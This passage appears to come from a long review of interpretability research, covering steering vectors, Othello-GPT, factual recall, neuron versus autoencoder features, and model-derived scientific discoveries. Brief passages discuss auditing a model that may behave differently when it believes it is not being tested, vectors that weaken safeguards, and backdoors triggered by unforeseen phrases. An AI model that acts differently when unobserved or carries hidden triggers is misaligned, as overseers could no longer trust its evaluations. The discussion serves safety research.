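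Hewitt found these vectors by optimising for this behaviour, so they don't show that ordinary steering vectors are as strange. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are no more natural, and that optimised vectors steer better. The result about strength is worrying for an audit either way, because Anthropic's team adjusted the strength of their vectors by hand to get the largest effect that left the model coherent, and a vector may not mean the same thing at that strength as at the one where someone interpreted it.

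A single concept name can also refer to two separate things in a model. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models as the models answered questionnaires about risk and performed tasks that involved taking risks. The directions that changed what the models said about themselves were largely separate from those that changed what they did. A researcher who located "risk-taking" from the questionnaires and steered it down might produce a model that describes itself as cautious but takes as many risks as before.

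Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, and can measure the change, doesn't much need to know what a vector represents. A vector that stops a model from looping without harming its other abilities is useful whether or not it represents repetition. A vector can also weaken a model's safeguards without anyone understanding how. Preventive steering and concept ablation can also be tested without relying on the concept's label, by checking how the fine-tuned model behaves once the intervention has stopped.

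An audit has no such test, because nobody knows how the model would behave if it really thought it wasn't being tested. Auditors have to base their confidence on agreement between vectors found in different ways. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, an SAE feature and a vector from a pair of prompts both increased several kinds of bad behaviour in the long conversations. The two could share a flaw, but this is less likely than for two vectors made from the same prompts.

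## What location explains about how a network works

Developers who want to remove a concept from a network, and auditors who want to suppress one, have a practical reason to ask where it is. It is less obvious why location matters to researchers who want to understand the network. Suppose a probe can detect from a chess model's activations after layer 12 whether the king is in check. Researchers would then know that the model represents check, and where, but not how it uses that information to choose a move. Knowing where a concept is helps them understand the network only if it helps show either that the concept is there at all or how the network uses it.

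### An old argument about brains

Psychologists have had much the same argument about brain scans. In 1999 the philosopher Jerry Fodor published an essay in the London Review of Books, "Let Your Brain Alone", asking why newspapers cared so much about which parts of the brain light up when people think about teapots. Fodor was willing to assume that the scans were accurate. But anyone who believes that thinking happens in the brain already accepts that thinking about teapots happens somewhere in it, and Fodor couldn't find a question about the mind whose answer depended on exactly where. He compared the brain to an engine. To understand how an engine works, a person needs to know that the carburettor mixes air into the petrol, but not where the carburettor is, unless they plan to take it out.

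Fodor did think it mattered whether the brain carries out different mental functions in different places. If it does, it may well carry them out in different ways. If it could do any task anywhere, it would probably use similar mechanisms for all of them. Evidence that nouns and verbs have separate areas is relevant to that old dispute, regardless of which area handles which.

In *What has functional neuroimaging told us about the mind (so far)?*, the psychologist Coltheart (2006) challenged researchers to state two psychological theories, show that one predicted a certain pattern of brain activity and the other predicted its absence, and produce a scan that favoured one of them. Coltheart claimed that no study had yet done this. Page (2006), in *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?*, similarly argued that theories of cognition often make no predictions about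 scans, and that knowing where a process happens would reveal little about how it happens.

Roskies (2009), in *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships*, replies that nothing could meet the challenge as Coltheart posed it. A theory stated purely in terms of mental processes predicts nothing about places in the brain unless someone adds an assumption that links the two. Roskies suggests treating activity in different structures as some evidence of different functions, and activity in the same structures as some evidence of the same function. Scans can then favour one theory over another. For example, people can direct their attention deliberately or have it captured by a sudden flash. If the two cases activate different brain networks, that supports the theory that the mind has two systems of attention.

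Henson (2006) adds that single results in psychology rarely settle anything, so it is unfair to expect scans to do so. In one of Henson's examples, people who see a familiar word sometimes remember seeing it before and sometimes just know that they did. These answers might come from two memory processes, or from one process that varies in strength. Henson's team had found one brain region that was more active when people remembered and another that was more active when they merely knew, which is easier to explain with two processes. The team later found that a single memory process could also explain the scans if one of the regions was checking uncertain memories. The scans didn't end the debate, but they led to a new theory, which Henson points out can be compared with the old ones in further experiments.

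Graham Kemp, of the University of Liverpool, wrote to the London Review of Books agreeing that the carburettor's position explains nothing by itself, but he thought it would be useful to discover that the carburettor is connected to the inlet port. Benjamin Martin Bly, Fodor's colleague at Rutgers, also wrote in, recalling that Fodor had complained in 1998 that nobody knew which brain structures our cognitive capacities depend on. Fodor answered that anyone with a camera can map what lights up, but investigating what those capacities depend on requires a hypothesis.

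### Why networks are a different case

Neuroscientists who use scans have to assume that a region that is active during a task helps to perform it. In a neural network, researchers can test that assumption by running the same prompt again with one activation changed. Brain injuries and magnetic stimulation also change what a brain does, but neither lets researchers copy the state of a thousand chosen cells from one thought into another. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Eric Ho of Goodfire contrasts the effort neuroscientists need to get any signal from a single neuron with the "perfect access" that interpretability researchers have.

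Researchers can read a network's numbers perfectly, but they still have to work out what the numbers mean. The link between places and functions has also failed some tests. As described earlier, probes could read a model's task from some single positions in the prompt, but patching those positions never made the model switch tasks. A neuroscientist who found such a place in a brain, with only a scanner, might have concluded that the brain represents the task there.

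Location also gives more information about connections in a network than in a brain scan. A component in layer 8 can use what an MLP in layer 12 computes only through a token that the model has already written. Kemp's point about the inlet port therefore applies to nearly every claim about layers. Coltheart's comparison of the brain to computer hardware, which Roskies quotes from an earlier article, applies less well to networks. Coltheart argued that knowing a computer's hardware reveals nothing serious about the software it runs, but a network's weights and activations are part of the software. Nobody is looking for the equivalent of Fodor's carburettor, which would be the particular chip in a data centre that computes layer 12.

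### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT comes close to meeting Coltheart's challenge. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The training data included no board or rules, but the next move the model ranked highest was illegal only about 0.01 per cent of the time.

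The model might have learned which moves tend to follow which, without representing a board, or it might have been keeping track of the discs. Only the second explanation predicts that changing an internal record of the board would change which moves the model treats as legal.

The researchers trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as empty, black or white. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong about only 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent when the network's weights were random. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. These differed by an average of 2.7 moves without the intervention and 0.1 with it. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

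This showed that the model represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. The researchers had to look in particular places to find it, but they would have reached the same conclusion if a different layer had worked best. So far, Fodor's distinction holds up well.

The exact direction mattered more than the layer. Linear probes in the original study had error rates of about 20 per cent or more, which suggested that the model stored the board in some complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes worked very well if they classified discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. If a direction has the value +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", a black disc registers as +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Black and white discs both average 0 over turns, so a linear probe for colour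 can't use that direction. A nonlinear probe can, by combining it with information about whose turn it is.

The discovery also gave a clue about how the model works. The rules of Othello are the same for both players when described in terms of "mine" and "theirs", so a network that uses these categories can apply the same computations on every turn. The discovery didn't show how the model works out the board from the moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a post about the same model, presents evidence that the model uses many small rules, each covering a particular arrangement of nearby squares. The board's location in the network doesn't show what individual neurons compute, so researchers had to study the neurons themselves to find these rules.

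Othello is an unusually favourable case because anyone can calculate the state of the board from the moves. Researchers therefore had perfect labels for every square and could say exactly which moves an altered board should allow. Researchers looking for deception don't have perfect labels, and they can't say exactly what a network should do when its representation of deception is altered.

### From a map of factual recall to its stages

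Causal tracing, the method behind ROME, showed that middle-layer MLPs matter for factual recall at the last token of the subject, and that attention matters later, at the end of the prompt. Several mechanisms are consistent with this finding. The MLPs might retrieve only the requested fact, or everything the model has stored about the subject. The words that specify which fact is requested could affect the computation early or late.

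Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) distinguished between these possibilities in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They blocked attention between selected tokens, a few layers at a time, to find where information from each part of the prompt reached the last token. With a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", information from the relation ("is owned by") arrived first, and information from the subject ("Beats Music") arrived in higher layers. They also converted the vector at the subject's last token into scores for words. By the middle layers, many words related to the subject scored highly, not just the answer to the prompt.

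"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" concludes that language models recall a fact in three stages. First, early MLPs add many of the subject's attributes to the residual stream at the subject's last token. Second, information about the relation moves to the end of the prompt. Third, attention heads there use that information to extract the right attribute. These heads often also store links between subjects and attributes in their weights.

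In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) revised the last stage. They found several mechanisms that each raise the score of the right answer, and none needs to identify it alone. With "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads raise the scores of words related to the Colosseum, and others raise the scores of countries. Suppose the first group adds 2 points each to "Italy" and "Rome", and the second adds 1.5 points each to "Italy", "France" and "Spain". "Italy" then has the highest score, 3.5 points, even though neither group singled it out.

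At a finer level, though, finding where a lookup happens hasn't always explained how it works. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind traced the lookup of athletes' sports to a few early MLP layers, but couldn't work out how the neurons in those layers perform it. More recently, Shone and Dunlap traced facts through single neurons by looking at what each neuron adds to the output. Each fact usually involved many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. The model recalled facts by several paths at once, which is consistent with the idea that their contributions add up.

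The causal tracing map helped researchers choose which components to experiment on next. They worked out the mechanism through later experiments designed to distinguish between competing accounts. The map was of little use for choosing the layer in which to edit a particular fact, so knowing a location can help researchers explain a network even when it doesn't help them intervene on it.

### Neurons or learned features

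All these results depend on which parts of the network researchers treat as units. In the two-neuron network, switching from single neurons to the difference between them removed the mismatch between what could be read from a unit and what the unit caused. The same problem arises in real models. If a researcher finds a concept in one feature of an SAE, but a second SAE trained on the same activations has no such feature, the location may reflect the first SAE more than the model.

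Researchers turned to learned features because neurons seemed unreadable. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a rater scored how interpretable parts of a small, one-layer model were, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median SAE feature scored 12. Superposition could explain why neurons were so hard to interpret. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) also cite superposition as the reason explanations based on single neurons can fail, and consider learned dictionaries such as SAEs a promising alternative.

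*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the drawbacks of learned features. An SAE only approximates the activations, and what it leaves out has no interpretation. It can split one concept into several features. A specific feature can also absorb cases that belong to a more general one. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because a snake feature activates instead. Neurons are part of the model itself, so they have none of the problems that come from training a second network.

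Whether anyone can understand a network's neurons depends partly on how many are needed to account for a behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their effect on the choice between the singular and plural verb, kept the highest-ranked ones, and fixed the rest at their average activations. About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two tokens as two, were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. Fixing only those 200 in the same way removed the preference almost completely. They are a tiny share of the model's neurons, and SAE features did no better.

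Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs for two reasons that have little to do with neurons. First, many had used the coordinates of the vector that an MLP adds to the stream, which are not neurons in the strict sense. Switching to the real neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the usual method for estimating each neuron's effect averages gradients over many steps and can be inaccurate. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by replacing it with RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers for a given input and so needs only a single backward pass.

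Arora and colleagues also repeated an earlier study of a question that takes two steps to answer, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The original study had used learned features to find an intermediate step at which the model represents Texas. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that perform the same kind of step, and steering them changed the answer. Together, the two studies are better evidence than either alone that the step is part of the model's computation and not an artifact of the method. But subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and small circuits aren't always easy to interpret.

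In autumn 2026, Goodfire published two pieces arguing that most neurons are readable too. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. An earlier project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

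Cammarata attributes most of the apparent jumble to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might conclude that the network had packed unrelated things together. Cammarata also reinterprets a famous early example. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found an image model that seemed to spread its car feature over several neurons for dogs. They inferred that later neurons would recover the car feature from the combination, but Cammarata now reports that none do.

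*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more systematic tests on another Qwen model. In the parts of the model the researchers tested, switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations made the model's predictions only 2.9 per cent worse. The researchers then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers switched off a neuron and used these predictions in its place, they repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

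The last of these tests is the most convincing, because a vague description would give poor predictions from token to token. It is much easier to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text. If the neuron responds to Colorado, a judge could do this well using the description "places in America". The researchers concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, and their descriptions work best for strong activations. Cammarata warns that his percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one treats as a single thing. The analyst's choices therefore still affect the result, even when the units are the network's own neurons.

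Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, which supports the same side. By moving outputs from one layer to another, they also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also show how a description can mislead. An automated description of their "John" neuron doesn't mention John, because it covers only what makes the neuron fire and not what the neuron then adds.

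In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) disputes that networks are as clean as Goodfire suggests. The 92.2 per cent figure comes from one model, a mixture of experts, and inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons on each token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent loss, and the largest needed 21.5 per cent. The largest model has so many more neurons that its smaller share was still about 20 times as many on each token. For someone trying to follow a computation, the number of neurons matters more than the share. Even if *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* is right that each neuron is readable, there could still be far too many to read by hand, though AI agents could share the work.

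*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that it is also unknown whether the results apply to the leading labs' models, whose architectures are secret.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests a way for both sides to be partly right. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs compression far more, with a great many neurons sharing its dimensions, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is correct, neurons are sensible units for describing what a network computes, and learned directions for describing what it passes from layer to layer. Researchers would then have to say which of these a location refers to. Nobody has shown this for large models, but it would explain why methods that seem to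 contradict each other both keep working.

### A concept in a known place

Researchers disagree about units and tools because nobody knows in advance where a network represents a concept. They can avoid this problem by inserting the concept at a location they choose. Zou, Sun and colleagues did this in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026) to investigate whether and how a model can report a change to its own activations.

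The prompt contains ten labelled tokens. In most of the runs, the researchers add a steering vector for some concept to the activation at one of the ten, without changing the text. The model has to give the label of the affected token, or answer "none". The researchers compare the model's scores for the eleven permitted answers before it writes anything, so it can't pick up clues from its own text, and no judge has to interpret its answer.

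Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. A model that detected nothing and always answered "none" would score 0. The table gives percentages averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens.

| Model | Right position, vector added | "None", nothing added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0 | 87.8 |

All three models did far better than guessing. They scored below 10 per cent with random vectors of the same length, so they weren't just reacting to the size of the disturbance. Llama's results are less impressive than its average suggests. When nothing had changed and the digits were in shuffled order, it answered "none" in only 13 per cent of runs, so it usually reported a change that wasn't there.

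Zou and colleagues then found 32 attention heads in the middle layers of each model, which they call gate heads, that affect whether the model reports a change at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which position it reports. To separate the two roles, the researchers took a run with no added vector and copied in the gate heads' outputs from a run with the vector at one token and the router heads' outputs from a run with the vector at another. The models named the router heads' token in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' token in 3 to 5 per cent. When the researchers instead set the gate heads to the values they have without the added vector, the models mostly stopped reporting a position, even though the router heads still carried information about it.

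So a model can have information about where a change occurred and still answer "none". The researchers could identify the components that create this gap between representing something and using it. They could also investigate why models located some concepts better than others, even though every vector had the same relative strength. An attention head sets how much weight to give a token by multiplying a query vector from the current token by a key vector from the other one. For the concepts that models located well, the main change in the keys was only 8 to 22 per cent larger than for the others, but the gate heads' queries responded to it 20 to 80 per cent more strongly. Whether a model reports a change therefore seems to depend more on how its heads respond to the change than on how large it is.

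These scores are not typical of all concepts, because Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave each model its best accuracy and kept only the 300 concepts that the model located best in a preliminary test. They tested the models on concepts and tokens they hadn't used to find the heads, but those concepts came from the same 300.

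## Learning about the world from a model's concepts

Most of the uses so far begin with a concept that people already understand, such as deception or a king being in check. But a model that is better than people at some task may have learned something they don't know, and finding it could teach them about chess or disease as well as about the network. *Explainable AI* (2026) makes an optimistic argument that the representations inside scientific models may reveal new principles if researchers can extract them properly.

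The argument has four premises. The model has to outperform people or existing methods, since otherwise people probably have little to learn from it. Researchers also have to be able to isolate the concept that gives the model its advantage, express it in terms people can use, and confirm it without relying on the model.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to start because AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses the network to explore how the game might continue. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in the network, although it was trained without any human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer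 in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players lack.

Nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so they took their contrasts from the search. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that the search had rated as worse, and looked for a vector v such that

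v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every move t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better and the worse line. If the plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Among the vectors that met these conditions, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which makes most entries zero. (Strictly, v = 0 also meets the conditions, so some margin is needed to exclude it.) Suppose the activations are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) on the better line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) on the worse one. The vector (1, 0) qualifies, because it gives 3 against 1 and 4 against 2. The vector (0, 1) fails on the second move, where it gives 2 against 3.

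Many of these vectors described only one position or something players already knew, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector, they collected more positions that met the same conditions, trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of them, and tested it on the rest. They used only versions that agreed with the final AlphaZero on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. Networks trained this way improved more than networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on random positions, so part of the benefit may come from better training material rather than any particular concept.

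The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in grandmasters' games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1 per cent of the vectors that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original vectors. A concept that strong players would recognise can still pass this test if it rarely comes up in human games.

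Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn three or four of the concepts each. They solved one set of puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved a new set on the same concepts. Each stage had four puzzles per concept, and nobody told the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
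| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. With that mix of results, the standard error across concepts can't be much below 0.3, so the average gain is at best about three standard errors from zero, rather than seven.

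The study also had no control group. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two stages at random, but there were so few that the second set could still have been easier. The players may also have simply learned to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The most useful control would have been grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to equally hard positions chosen without concept vectors. If they had improved as much, locating concepts would not have been necessary for players to learn from AlphaZero. Orgad and colleagues list the study as highly validated work, which seems generous given that it had four players and no control group.

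The researchers counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so strictly speaking, the test measured agreement with the model. This matters less in chess than it would elsewhere, because AlphaZero's playing strength is independent evidence that its moves are good.

It's harder to say what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. Another puzzle for the same concept involved a slow queen move and an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what the two puzzles have in common, and they taught the concepts through examples because they could not describe them adequately in words.

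This may be a general problem with strong models. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy from early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent from deeper ones. Schut and colleagues had searched late layers, where they expected to find the most new knowledge. If both results hold more widely, the layers that contain the most new knowledge may also be the hardest to explain in human terms.

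### Known diagnoses inside language models

In medicine, researchers have mostly started with concepts that doctors already use. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) looked for 17 broad categories of disease in 11 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, each with a diagnosis code assigned by a trained coder. For each category, they compared the average activity of sparse autoencoder features in summaries inside and outside the category, and turned the difference into a direction.

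The categories were readable at nearly every depth. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best single feature scored 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models. The effect of steering depended much more on the layer. In one Qwen model, the difference in effect between the weakest and strongest steering was 0.283 at some layers and 0.022 at others where the concept was about equally readable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that steering works best late in a network, in the layers that determine how the answer is expressed. Their Gemma results don't fit this well, because the best layers for steering were early, and for two of the models the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

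The summaries included the section that gives the discharge diagnosis, so the text often contained the answer. This doesn't fully explain the results, since only two or three of the ten best features for a category responded to the name of a diagnosis on its own. The category names may be a bigger problem. The paper lists codes 390 to 459 as diseases of the sense organs, but in the official classification they are circulatory diseases, and every later category name is also shifted by one. The results are unaffected if this is only a misprint, but if the researchers labelled the notes this way, the direction they call "respiratory" represents digestive disease.

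The practical gains were small. Steering three models towards the correct category as they wrote produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases. On a separate multiple-choice task, telling a model that it was a specialist in the right field raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points, and this did not require locating any concepts inside the model.

Two raters, a surgeon in training and a medical student, also compared pairs of answers to orthopaedic questions. They preferred the answer with more activity along the relevant direction in 56 per cent of pairs, which is compatible with chance, and in 76 per cent of the quarter of pairs where the difference in activity was largest. This is some evidence from outside the model that the direction tracks something clinicians value, but the raters did not judge whether a patient had the disease. The study shows that researchers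 can isolate medical concepts in these models, but not whether the models have any that doctors lack.

### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* is closer to a discovery. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained a model, Pleiades, on these fragments and on chemical marks on the DNA called methylation. A classifier built on Pleiades distinguished people with Alzheimer's from healthy people about as well as leading protein-based blood tests.

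Nine sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The team had expected the classifier to rely on methylation, because earlier research had linked methylation to Alzheimer's. Probes could read methylation from the model as well as fragment length.

This suggested a hypothesis that could be tested without Pleiades, because a laboratory can measure the length of DNA fragments directly. Goodfire calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, 2,478 in total, and kept the 11 most consistent. It then trained a simple classifier on data from 81 people to separate patients from controls using these 11 measures, and tested it on 25 people from another study. A score of 0.5 again means chance.

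| Measurements used | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than chance in people the classifier had not seen, but with only 25 people, the intervals overlap too much to show that length is a better marker than methylation. Goodfire also tested its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease. It scored 0.51, so it probably isn't detecting brain disease in general.

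The test confirmed an association between fragment length and the disease outside the model, but only in a small group. It is still a guess that fragment length reflects the disease itself. For example, if a clinic left patients' blood standing longer than volunteers' blood, white cells breaking down in the tube could change the mix of fragments. Goodfire says that length may track either real pathology or a confounder, and reports that larger studies are under way. The biotechnology news site GEN made the stronger claim that Pleiades had demonstrated a new class of biomarkers.

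### Risk markers in hospital scans

*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger search. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract 4,285 features from models of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, then tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diseases one to four years later. Because this involved 604,185 tests, they required a p-value below 0.05/604,185, or about 8 in 100 million. In the first group of 14,652 patients, 4,463 associations involving 397 features met this threshold.

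About 69 per cent of them reappeared in a second group of patients from the same institution and 74 per cent at another site. At a third site, in a different state, 55 per cent of those from scans and reports reappeared.

Many of the features were already familiar to doctors. A feature for cirrhosis predicted liver cancer at every site, and each standard deviation increase in its activity multiplied the odds by 1.6 to 2.6. Rediscoveries like this help check the method. Other features were less familiar, and nearly half of the high-risk imaging features did not consistently appear in the radiologists' written reports.

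Holland and colleagues also compared the features with published risk markers, which doctors could have used instead. An AI agent searched 342,647 papers for these markers and reproduced 411 of them in the same data. For each disease, the researchers chose the ten strongest features and ten strongest markers in the first group of patients. In new patients, 64.8 per cent of the features' associations held up, compared with 41.2 per cent of the markers'. The features had an advantage because there were about ten times as many to choose from, but searching widely is the main reason to use a model here.

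The later diagnoses came from hospital records, so the associations are facts about patients and not just about the model. But the features exist only as the output of a model and an autoencoder. To confirm a feature independently, someone would have to work out what it responds to in a scan and measure that another way.

### When the concept is a shortcut

Some of the features in *Glyph* respond to tubes, drains and the traces of earlier surgery. A drain visible on a scan may predict illness very well, because doctors put drains into patients who are already ill. A researcher who labelled a feature that responds to drains "abdominal abnormality" might think they had found an early sign of disease. Testing at another hospital wouldn't expose the mistake, because doctors there use drains for the same reasons. Many associations with general illness became weaker when Holland and colleagues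 adjusted for confounders, but they could adjust only for what the hospitals had recorded.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, object to the whole approach of learning about the world from a model's concepts, arguing that interpretability explains the model and not the world. A model learns whatever helps it predict, and a shortcut can help as much as a cause. Their clearest example is an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who trained models to predict the orbits of planets. The predictions were accurate, but probing showed that the models had not learned Newtonian mechanics. A better method of locating concepts wouldn't help in such a case, because the models don't contain the law.

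Results in biology are mixed. Posner and colleagues note that researchers have found features for known structures, such as binding sites, in models of proteins. Models of gene activity have been less informative about causes. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, examined over 107,000 features in Geneformer and scGPT, two such models. Between 29 and 59 per cent matched entries in databases of known biology. But Kendiukhov found evidence of which genes control which for only 5 of 48 transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, even in the better of two tests. Two genes may be active together because a third controls both, and a model can predict one from the other without representing the third.

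The objection is strong against treating a model's feature as a finding about the world, but weaker against using features to decide what to test. Fragment length could turn out to matter in Alzheimer's even if Pleiades learned nothing about why. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) considers a program that fits a formula to gravitational data and returns Newton's law with an extra term, α/r³. Physicists would have to test the extra term as they would any other proposed discovery.

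### What would justify acting on a finding

Before relying on a new marker, a clinician would need to know what it measures, preferably something a laboratory or radiologist can check without the model. The marker would have to work in patients from other hospitals, with the cut-off fixed in advance, and among people whose samples and scans were handled the same way. It should also provide information that doctors' existing tests don't.

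The people in the study should resemble those who will take the test. About half of the people in Goodfire's training group had Alzheimer's. Where the disease is rarer, false alarms can outnumber real cases, as they do for monitors that look for rare attacks. For example, a test might catch 80 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 20 per cent of healthy people. In a group where half are ill, 80 per cent of its positive results would be correct, but in a group where 5 per cent are ill, only 17 per cent would be.

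A marker can be useful for diagnosis without causing the disease, as long as its link with the disease holds wherever doctors use it. But a scientist who wants to treat Alzheimer's by changing how DNA breaks up would need to show through experiments in cells, animals and eventually patients that the change affects the disease. Steering Pleiades along its fragment-length features could show only how the model's predictions would change.

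## Is locating concepts worth the effort?

Finding a concept in a network doesn't always help with the task that prompted the search. In AxBench, linear probes detected topics almost perfectly but were among the worst tools for steering a model towards them. Researchers who accept such results still disagree about how much effort to spend on locating concepts. Some want a full account of how networks work, and treat each concept they locate as a step towards it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants to look inside a model only when that helps with a chosen task and simpler methods have failed. Orgad and colleagues would judge the research by the decisions it leads to. Some critics doubt that anyone can break systems this complex into understandable parts.

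Some researchers have moved between these positions. In January 2025, Bilal Chughtai, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda helped Sharkey and colleagues set out the open problems in reverse engineering networks. By December, all three had signed Google DeepMind's argument for giving reverse engineering less priority.

### A step towards a full account

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes an ambitious hope that people will one day read a neural network as they read a computer program. A programmer has to know what a program's variables stand for to follow its calculations, and locating concepts would give people that knowledge about a network.

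The argument depends on a network having parts people can understand, and on people being able to work out how those parts affect each other. It also depends on a full account being worth the wait because it would justify conclusions that testing can't. Testers can show that a model behaves well on the inputs they try, but a backdoor might be triggered only by a phrase they never think of. Orgad and colleagues hold a different position overall, but they also doubt that anyone could rule out backdoors or deception from the outside. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called working out what models are thinking "a task of overriding importance".

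Goodfire's recent work has made the assumption about parts more plausible. The early evidence that networks are tangled came largely from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that researchers could interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than one type of car, but did not combine unrelated things. If language models behave the same way, researchers could study their neurons without first training a second network to separate the concepts.

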